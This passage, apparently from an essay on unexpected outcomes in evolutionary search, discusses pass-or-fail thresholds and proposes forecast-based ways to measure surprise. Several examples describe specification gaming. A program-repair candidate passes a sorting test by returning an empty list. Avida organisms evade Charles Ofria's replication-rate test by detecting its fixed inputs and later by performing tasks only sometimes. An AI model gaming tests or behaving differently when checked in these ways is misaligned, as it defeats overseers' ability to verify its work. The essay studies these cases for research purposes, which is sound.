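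Fitness functions have also led to new designs that do what the designers wanted. In one experiment, MAP-Elites searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought walking without any foot touching the ground was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Because MAP-Elites ranks candidates only within a niche, this gait did not have to be faster than ordinary walking.

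The collection also includes useful surprises from worlds without a programmed fitness function. Thomas Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but its first run without a crash produced parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves.

### Whether a threshold prevents gaming

A pass-or-fail threshold removes the reward for taking a loophole to extremes. If creatures had to average only 0.1 metres per second, Sims's 2-metre tower would pass and a 20-metre tower would earn no extra reward. But the threshold would still not distinguish the 2-metre tower, which exploits a loophole, from a creature that walked at that speed.

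In another program-repair experiment, researchers tested whether a sorting program put numbers in order. A candidate passed by always returning an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. Under a pass-or-fail criterion, hidden selection for robustness could help this trick spread, as easy mazes do in minimal criterion coevolution, because mutations would probably break fewer empty-list programs than programs that sort.

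Programs in Avida evolved to evade a pass-or-fail test set by Charles Ofria. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so the system measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates later rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

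Ofria then varied the inputs, but the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing organisms that would have replicated faster than their ancestors.

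The test gave no reward for doing more than passing. The pressure to evade it came from the main environment, where faster programs left more descendants. A population that only drifted under the same criterion would face less pressure to evolve such behaviour, though the behaviour could still evolve if it helped more offspring pass.

These cases do not compare the same loophole under a threshold and under a score. A controlled study could put a known loophole in a task and run the task many times under each, with the same mutations. It should measure how many runs find the loophole, how much of each population uses it and how far the exploit goes. A threshold might limit how far the exploit goes without reducing the other two measures.

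### How to measure surprise

The anecdotes show that these things can happen, and often how, but they cannot show how frequently, because researchers volunteered the stories, the organisers chose the best ones, and nobody counted the experiments without surprises. Fitness functions are also common in engineering work, so they would appear often in such a collection even if they rarely caused surprises. Suppose 90 experiments use a fitness function and 10 do not. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second produce a surprise, the collection could contain nine stories with fitness functions and three without, despite the higher rate in the second group.

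Another difficulty is that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the result. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, or comparing their reports with physiological signals recorded while they work. A program can also calculate a form of surprise. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) uses such a measure alongside novelty to guide a search, and reports gains in efficiency and robustness. But a measure can help a program explore without matching what people find surprising.

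Recording predictions before the runs would test this more directly. People familiar with the task could list the behaviours they expect, with a probability for each and one for "something else". For Chromaria, they might have estimated how likely the creatures were to steer by colour or by compass. Judges who did not know which selection rule produced each result could then classify the behaviours. If the forecasters gave an outcome probability $p$, its surprise in bits would be

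$$s = -\log_2 p.$$

Suppose forecasters give a robot an 80% chance of walking, a 15% chance of crawling and a 5% chance of doing something else. Walking then scores 0.3 bits, and doing something else scores 4.3 bits.

Comparing raw scores would unfairly favour drift, because a process can be unpredictable without being surprising. If forecasters expect 16 equally likely behaviours, every outcome scores 4 bits, just as they expected. The study should therefore subtract the average surprise that the forecasts themselves imply,

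$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The expected surprise is about 0.9 bits for the robot and 4 bits for the 16 behaviours. If half the robots walk and half do something else, their average surprise is 2.3 bits, 1.4 more than expected. The process with 16 equally likely behaviours has no excess surprise.

The judges would also need to record whether each behaviour was useful and whether it exploited a fault in the test. Otherwise, a robot that walked on its elbows and a program that deleted the answer files could receive the same score.
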